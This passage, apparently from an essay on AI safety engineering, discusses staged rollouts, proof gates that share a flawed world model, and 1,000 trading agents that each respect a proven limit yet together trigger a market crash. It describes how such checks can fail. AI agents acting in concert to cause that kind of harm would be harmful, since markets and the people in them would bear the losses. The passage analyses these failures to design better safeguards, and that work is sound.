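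A cheaper safeguard is to install each new version at ten companies first and wait. This catches any fault that shows up quickly, as CrowdStrike's did. It will probably miss a fault that depends on a rare event, such as a nationwide heatwave, because the trial will end before the event happens. Companies could also use different controllers so that a fault in one doesn't stop them all, but Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often share mistakes.

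Proof gates can also create a shared weakness if they rely on the same world model. If the model used by all 1,000 gates overestimates how much current a power line can carry in extreme heat, they will all approve the same dangerous plan on the same afternoon. Although the proof removes shared faults in the controller, it doesn't remove shared errors in the model. Requiring a plan to pass under two independently built models would help, unless both groups of engineers made the same wrong assumption.

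Other catastrophic accidents come from systems that each behave acceptably on their own. One Delphi expert mentioned correlated AI agents that set off a financial meltdown. Suppose 1,000 trading agents are each proven never to sell more than 0.1 percent of a market's daily volume in an hour. If they all run the same model and react to the same news, together they can sell a full day's volume in an hour without any agent breaking its limit.

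Ruling this out with proofs would require a world model that predicts how all the other traders respond, which depends on human decisions that are hard to model. The exchange can instead suspend trading when prices fall too quickly. This rule check works because every agent's orders have to pass through the exchange.
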